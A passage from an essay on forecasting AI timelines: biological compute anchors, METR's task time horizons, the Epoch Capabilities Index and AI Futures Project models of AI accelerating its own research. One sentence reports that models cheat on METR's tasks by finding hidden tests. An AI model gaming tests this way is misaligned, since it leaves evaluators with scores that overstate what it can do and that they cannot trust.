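before adulthood. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, slightly less than this. Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022, and by outside estimates OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26 before its release in early 2025. If the computing in the largest training runs has since grown by 3.6 times a year, which is close to the recent trend, it reached about 10^27 by the end of 2026. That is a thousand times what a person's brain does while growing up, and these models still can't do everything a person can.

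One explanation is that the estimate of the brain's computing power is too low, but the error would have to be very large. At 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a childhood comes to 10^26 FLOP, which developers have also passed. At 10^21 FLOP per second, it would come to 10^30 FLOP, which they have not reached, but Carlsmith considers it unlikely that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP per second.

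A better explanation is that people learn more from the same amount of computing. Babies are born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and they need far less data than language models do. Cotra expected this difference, so she set her median for the lifetime anchor at 10^28 instead of 10^24. Her reasons were that engineers usually build things that are less efficient than their natural counterparts, and that AI models trained with nearly as much computing as a brain performs during childhood had not transformed the world.

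*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, an essay from 2021, considers what would happen if researchers worked out how the brain learns and copied its method. The lifetime figure would then be the relevant one. A forecaster who thinks this is likely has reason to expect that human-level AI could come soon after the discovery, because companies have passed 10^24 FLOP and would already have enough computing power to use it. Having enough computing power doesn't help predict when someone will make the discovery.

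### Can the brain's computing date anything?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that the whole method is mistaken, including the estimates by Moravec and Open Philanthropy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing FLOP is no better, because brains and AI models use computing in such different ways that there is no reason for the amounts to match.

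Yudkowsky thought that the amount of computing needed for AGI falls whenever people find a better way to build AI. A forecaster in 2020 could estimate the cost of training a giant neural network, but by the time anyone could afford it, researchers would probably have found a cheaper method. He therefore expected AGI earlier than Cotra did, but doubted that anyone could calculate a date.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors can still limit the plausible dates. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he denies that Cotra's argument requires today's kind of neural network to succeed. His post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on the blog Cold Takes, accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful. He argues that if developers can eventually afford to build transformative AI by an expensive,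 unimaginative method, a cheaper method can only bring the date forward, so an estimate for the expensive method gives a rough upper limit on the date.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks AGI is centuries away. Anyone who accepts that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and will be affordable by the middle of the century, can't also hold that view. But if Cotra's 2050 was a rough upper limit, the best guess should have been earlier, as Yudkowsky argued.

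Karnofsky's limit also holds only if computing power is the main thing missing. No amount of training will produce a good shopkeeper if the examples don't contain what a shopkeeper has to learn. According to one enthusiastic review of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra published the work, people who think data is the bottleneck can still use her framework by assuming a higher computing requirement that falls more slowly. They can, but the figures then depend mostly on their beliefs about data and very little on the comparison with the brain.

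### What Cotra's inputs got wrong

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. She has since given a median in the early 2030s, but for a milestone that is easier to reach.

Cotra's model gives much later dates with other people's forecasts as inputs. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on mostly geopolitical questions, forecast some of the same trends. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, replaces Cotra's forecasts with theirs but keeps the anchors, so the assumptions about the brain don't change. The chance that the training is affordable by 2050 falls from about 46% to 20%, and the median moves about 30 years later, to about 2080.

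Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecasts by Cotra and Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, with what AI companies did. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computing, though they ignored the trend towards longer training runs. They greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%, roughly tripling each year. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the predicted 3.6.

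Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, falling to one forty-fourth by 2019. That is an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly measure progress on a task that no AI can perform yet. Even without this adjustment, her figure would have been too low. Astral Codex Ten explains that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, than on hard tasks at the frontier.

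A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, a training run of 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 achieves about as much as one of 10^30 would have with 2020 methods. That is more than Cotra's 10^28 for the lifetime anchor, but still only a hundredth of the median for short examples. Developers would reach the remaining medians in these years if effective compute kept growing at a constant rate:

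| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Growing 2.5 times a year | Growing 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 2032 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2034 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2038 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2055 | 2037 |

For the medium horizon, which Cotra considered most likely, the choice of growth rate changes the date by seven years. The later dates in the last column aren't realistic. If computing gets cheaper at the rate Cotra assumed and training runs don't get longer, the cost of a run would have to rise from $1 billion in 2026 to more than $40 trillion by 2037. Growth in spending will slow long before that, and progress in algorithms may slow with it.

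When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, it gave a date of about 2030, which matches what many people now expect. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound and that one bad input spoiled the forecast. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the comparison tested only how fast developers would approach the target. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether the required computing was anywhere near the anchors.

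It also didn't settle Yudkowsky's argument. He expected new methods to make the old calculations irrelevant, and the most important change since then is that models do much more computing while they answer a question. Cotra's model leaves this out because it covers only training. Astral Codex Ten considers the change too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky was right that AI would advance faster than a median of 2050 implied, and much of the difference came from better methods.

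### The brain as a yardstick

Forecasters started from the brain because it was the only system known to have human abilities, and no AI in 1988, or even in 2020, was close enough to having them for anyone to judge how much more computing power it needed. Forecasters can use the brain as evidence without believing that human intelligence is special.

But a single figure for the brain doesn't show how much the requirements differ between tasks. If someone takes ten seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers, their brain does about 10^16 FLOP in that time by Carlsmith's central estimate, whereas a computer needs one multiplication. The brain is a much better guide for the evolutionarily older skills of seeing and moving, and Moravec based his estimate on seeing. A forecaster who uses the same figure for every kind of work will predict that AI can do some of it decades later than it actually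 can, and may predict the rest too early. Current AI has an uneven record, as we'd expect if the right figure varies from task to task.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's work with the right software, and didn't claim that AI needs that much. A machine might do the same work with far less. Treating the brain's figure as a minimum would be human exceptionalism, because it assumes that nobody can design anything more efficient than the one example we know.

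Forecasters can now measure AI directly, and some no longer use the brain as a reference point. AI Futures Project uses the length of the coding tasks that AI models can complete to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. This method still compares machines with people, since researchers measure the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

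## Extending trends in what AI systems can do

Most benchmarks stop working as direct measures of AI once the best models score close to 100%, because they can no longer distinguish between those models. A score of 70% on one test may also be a much greater achievement than 70% on another. METR instead measures the length of task that an AI can complete, so forecasters can draw a line through past measurements and extend it to tasks of any length.

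### Ability measured in human time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced this measure and called it the time horizon. METR now calculates it as follows:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions, and a computer can check the result.
2. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length.
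3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes 80%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's first set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures posted on the forum LessWrong by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points make b about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 a 39% chance of completing a four-hour task.

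A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster. An agent with this horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

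### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new measurements of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to October 2024 and estimates that growth became 40% faster, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Forecasters often simplify this to a doubling time of seven months until mid-2024 and four months since. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every four.

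The table combines METR's January estimates with later figures for Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and for Mythos Preview from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
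| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Models can also cheat, for instance by finding the hidden tests that a program has to pass. METR (2026) said its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated such attempts.

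*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended the measurements with much longer tasks. According to a report in The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This is close to the earlier trend, since starting from 16 hours in April and doubling every four months gives 45 hours by October. But most of the human times in the new set of tasks are also estimates.

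Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect AI time horizons more than they affect the horizons' growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with different assumptions about these times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such errors mostly cancel out when we compare models.

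The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for estimating the growth rate. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

### An index built from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI introduced it in October 2025 because models were reaching the top of one benchmark after another, which made it hard to compare the best models using any single score. The index relies on a statistical model in which a score depends on the gap between a model's ability C and a benchmark's difficulty D:

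score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests, as chess ratings can rank players who have never played each other.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. In a separate analysis covering both types of model, Epoch looked for when growth in the best score changed, and found that it became 90% faster in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models came out.

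A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the work a model can do, so we can't tell from a 14-point gain which jobs it can now do. The index rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially. These trends are compatible because, when the horizon grows exponentially, the number of doublings rises in a straight line. If the horizon doubles three times a year, one doubling corresponds to about five points.

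The index and the time horizon both accelerated in 2024, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both rely heavily on programming and other work that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on this kind of task. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### From three hours to a month

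Suppose that the best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in spring 2026. This is about a fifth of Mythos Preview's 16 hours at 50%, close to the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 3.1) = 5.75

If each doubling takes four months, the doublings will take 23 months in total, and AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by spring 2028. If each takes seven months, the total is 40 months, and AI would reach that level in autumn 2029.

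The growth rate affects the forecast more than the starting point does. If the true horizon in spring 2026 was only half as long as estimated, reaching a month takes one more doubling, which adds four or seven months, depending on the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, as it did for models released since 2024, it reaches a month in autumn 2027.

A model with an 80% horizon of one month could do a lot of valuable programming. Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if their results also applied to real software work. But the horizon covers only coherent tasks that people can't easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of an office worker's month consists of short tasks and conversations, and METR says that an eight-hour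 horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

It may be hard to tell when AI can do tasks of this length. If METR timed three people on each of 20 month-long tasks at $100 an hour, it would pay them about $1 million, and some of them would fail the tasks. A forecaster who uses this milestone may have to rely on estimates of how long most of the tasks take people.

### Newcomers and reliability

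The people METR times are skilled but have never seen the code before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for years might need far less time. The comparison is fair to the AI, which is also new to the code, but for a company that wants to replace experienced staff, it overstates the length of the tasks AI can do. If an experienced engineer works three times as fast as a newcomer, a month of their work corresponds to about 500 hours on METR's scale. Reaching that horizon takes about 1.6 more doublings than reaching a month of a newcomer's work, or about six more months if the horizon doubles every four months.

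A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs, and even 80% may be. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's logistic curve puts its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, explores the idea that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. On that assumption, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about two minutes. This model fits less well at 80%, where it predicts 44 minutes instead of the measured 25.

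METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability. If so, requiring more reliability only delays the date. On GPT-5's curve, the 80% horizon is about 50 times the 99% horizon, a gap of 5.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI systems would therefore be able to do month-long tasks with 99% reliability almost two years after they could do them with 80% reliability.

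An AI system needs to be more reliable when its mistakes do more damage before anyone finds them. A programmer can throw away code that fails its tests and ask for another attempt, but a café that forgets to order bread can't sell sandwiches that day. A manager who makes 20 small decisions a day and gets each right 99.9% of the time has only a 57% chance of getting through four weeks without a mistake. Human managers make mistakes too, so an agent's ability to notice and repair its mistakes matters as much as how rarely it makes them. Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons had lengthened partly because the models had become better at adapting to their mistakes, which was one of the main reasons for the increase.

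### Clean tasks and messy work

Most jobs don't come with complete instructions and an automatic test. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running tests on it. It also found similar exponential trends in several other fields, although the horizons differed greatly. If agents improve at messy work at the same rate, they will eventually reach the same level on it, but later than the trend predicts.

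Some AI companies now publish data on their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform on the research that employees give them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A single time horizon for all research work would not show this difference.

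The writer and investor Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons at 80% success. Faisal reports estimates of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that METR-style horizons for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam had to convert scores on the Epoch index into METR horizons, which adds uncertainty, but the conversion probably didn't create the gap. Doubling 3.1 hours every four months gives 8.8 hours by October 2026, which is also about 33 times 16 minutes. Starting from real work instead of METR's tasks changes the extrapolation considerably:

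| Kind of work | Starting 80% horizon | Doublings to one month | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours | 5.75 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| OpenAI staff's tasks, October 2026 | 16 minutes | 9.3 | Late 2029 | Spring 2032 |

Even the later dates depend on the assumption that AI improves as fast at real work as at benchmark tasks. Naam argues that it doesn't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, though, and employees may assign harder work as they come to trust the models, which would make the measured horizon grow more slowly than the models' ability. Naam also responds to critics who say that some of the assigned tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data,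 may be far ahead.

METR's November update also tested models on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR has too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time, so nobody can yet use this trend to forecast a date.

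Epoch AI has a similar record of its own work. Hong and colleagues report that in February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to have AI do his job, and it failed every task. Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. The best models' 65% score in October was on a wider set of tasks, so we can't calculate a growth rate from the two results, but they suggest that progress on messy work hasn't stopped.

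The café and online businesses that lost money under Andon Labs' agents also involved messy work, but these results are hard to place on METR's scale. Ordering bread takes a person a few minutes, and GPT-5 could already do most software tasks of that length. But the café's agent had to remember to order it every day, along with many other things. METR's long tasks test whether an agent can keep working on one problem, so the results are good evidence about programming but much weaker evidence about managing a café.

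### Whether the trend will continue

Horizons have grown while AI companies have rapidly increased the computing power they use, which the companies can't keep doing forever. Growth in the computing power used for reinforcement learning may slow first. This training took a small share of companies' computing budgets in 2024, so they could expand it very quickly, but once it takes up much of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months until spring 2027 and every seven months after that, it will reach a working month in late 2028, about eight months later than if it had kept doubling every four months.

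Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing computing power, and AI may help find them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The trend may also not be exponential. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which eventually rises even faster. METR sees no sign of a slowdown, but the trend could still be S-shaped, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. If an S-curve is fitted to the early part alone, small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

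Growth could also become faster than exponential. Someone who can do a two-month project can probably do a four-month one, so AI may need fewer new skills for each doubling as tasks get longer. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 5.75 doublings take 18 months instead of 23, and the date moves to autumn 2027.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold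 increases.

This could explain some of the apparent acceleration, since the best models' horizons passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, but it can't explain all of it. Above that range, horizons grew from an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 nine months later, which is one doubling every 3.7 months. The confidence intervals are too wide to establish a rate from two models, but the results don't suggest that growth slowed above the easy range.

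### Continual learning and the change of opinion

In 2025 many people who followed AI closely thought that longer tasks and higher scores would not be enough, because models could not keep learning from experience after training, as employees do. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said in October 2025 that agents good enough to work like employees were about a decade away, partly because they lacked this ability, called continual learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once a company releases it. The model can read notes about last week's work, but doing that work doesn't make it better at the job.

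In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who each get one attempt. After each pupil makes a mistake, the teacher writes instructions for the next, who has also never played. Nobody learns to play well this way, however good the instructions become.

Progress in 2025 also disappointed people who had expected a sudden leap. Ryan Greenblatt had thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded instead that progress was somewhat faster than before but had involved no very large jumps, even though companies had trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. In the discussion under tdo's post, a reader called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, whose faster-than-exponential curve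 reached four hours by the end of 2025. The reader couldn't see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear that year. If the best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours by spring 2026, it had grown more than sevenfold in about eight months. The reader was probably right about 2025, but the curve was only a few months early.

Software agents changed many people's minds in early 2026. METR had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably. Agents also wrote an imperfect web browser and C compiler, projects that would take a person working alone many weeks or months. By March, Cotra thought her January forecast for the end of the year was much too conservative.

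This evidence shows that AI can do long programming projects without continual learning, but not that it can do other work without it. METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge, and a programmer can put much of what an agent needs to know into the code and its documentation. A shopkeeper's knowledge of suppliers and regular customers is harder to write down. Someone who thought in 2025 that running a shop requires continual learning has little reason to change their mind because of a compiler, though they should expect an Automated Coder sooner.

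Companies may also find ways around the problem, such as giving models more room for notes or retraining them often on records of their work. More room for notes might stop the café's agent from forgetting bread orders, but it wouldn't necessarily make the agent better at judging how much bread to buy.

Opinions still differed widely in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to 2027. They assumed no deliberate slowdown and made the change mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. On 21 November, Naam argued that data from real work contradicted forecasts like theirs.

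Researchers could test whether a lack of continual learning is what keeps AI agents from replacing employees. They could give an agent and a new hire the same job for three months and compare how much each improves between the first month and the third. If the person improves much more, even when the agent keeps good notes, time horizons measured on self-contained tasks will continue to make AI look closer to replacing employees than it is.

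## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Forecasters who extend a trend in time horizons or benchmark scores assume that the research behind it will continue much as before. That assumption fails if AI does a growing share of the research. Agents that write code and run experiments help a company's researchers find improvements sooner, so the next model is better and can take over more of the work. The shortest published timelines depend on this feedback loop.

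### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

AI can speed up research only as far as the remaining human work allows. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast, and the speedup couldn't exceed 2 even if AI did its half instantly. If AI does 90% of the work, the limit is 10, and at 99% it is 100. Automation can therefore have modest effects for years and very large ones once AI takes over the last few tasks.

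Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose AI does all the research, an AI that is twice as capable does it twice as fast, and the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much, the first three doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

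Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well, and working faster doesn't give them more chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested a formula for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

Ten times the labour with the same chips makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. In the example above, an AI twice as capable would speed up research by a factor of 1.46 (2^0.55) instead of 2. If each doubling still needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, each one takes slightly longer, and progress no longer accelerates unless the company keeps adding chips. Fairly small disagreements about these quantities can change a forecast from explosive to steady progress.

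### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model, a simulation by the AI Futures Project, combines these factors. It calculates how fast human researchers, AI agents and chips increase effective compute, then adds the improved AI to the research workforce. AI helps by writing code and choosing good experiments, an ability the group calls research taste. In August 2026 the group added to the model the time it takes to train a new AI, because a better algorithm doesn't help until a company has trained an AI with it.

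The model's forecast date depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The model originally estimated this requirement from time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder must have. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

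Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much revenue such a company will have when it first has an Automated Coder. They assume that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years, and they expect growth to slow. Revenue only loosely tracks coding ability, because it also depends on prices and on how many of its chips a company uses to serve customers.

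They give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. If uplift is u today, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, and uplift minus one doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and a threshold of 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings and takes 21 months. The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

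| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 1.04x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Threshold of 10x | 16 months | December 2027 |
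| Threshold of 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo considers 1.04x roughly the lowest plausible value for uplift in August, and starting from there instead of 2x delays the date by less than two years. The doubling time matters more than it appears to in the table, because there is so little evidence for it. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25x from one model and 4x from another seven months later. By those reports, uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the second model, Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues.

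The two surveys aren't very comparable, though. The 1.25x was the median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey. Employees who always exaggerate by the same proportion wouldn't distort the growth rate much, but growing enthusiasm or a change in who answers could.

In the full model, growth in uplift speeds up as AI gets close to doing every coding task. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods give similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person guessed all the inputs and the methods all reflect the same recent progress in coding. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Eli Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing his inputs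 for it.

### How the medians moved

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030, although the group's model at the time gave December 2028. Lifland explained in episode 50 of AXRP (2026) that the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

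The group has since published these medians for the Automated Coder:

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change came mostly from new time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The August medians differ by about two years, but the late tails differ far more. Kokotajlo's forecast reaches a 90% chance of an Automated Coder in April 2030, and Lifland's in October 2070.

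The group's November forecast of 2027 is for a later milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, and assumes no deliberate slowdown. A company would have such an AI if it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

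They estimated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Keeping only the simulated futures that match this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match their estimate of a 1.2x speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations, such as extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

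Discarding the simulations that don't match what happened is reasonable if the model is right and only its inputs were wrong. But if the model assigned a very low probability to what happened, the model itself may be wrong, and the few simulations that remain may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

### Measurements of uplift

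Estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work range from almost nothing to twelvefold. The lowest, 1.04x to 1.2x, come from an experiment METR ran with newer tools after its 2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down. In February 2026 METR said these figures were unreliable and probably too low. More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and these are probably the people it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't measure time reliably when developers ran several agents at once.

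Self-reported figures are higher. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4x to 2x. The gap makes sense if people use AI for many tasks that otherwise wouldn't have been worth their time.

The same respondents put their increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The gain above 1x doubled in about seven months during the first year, and their prediction implies that the next doubling will take about 20 months. That is much slower than the five-month doubling Kokotajlo assumes for coding, although value and coding speed are different measures.

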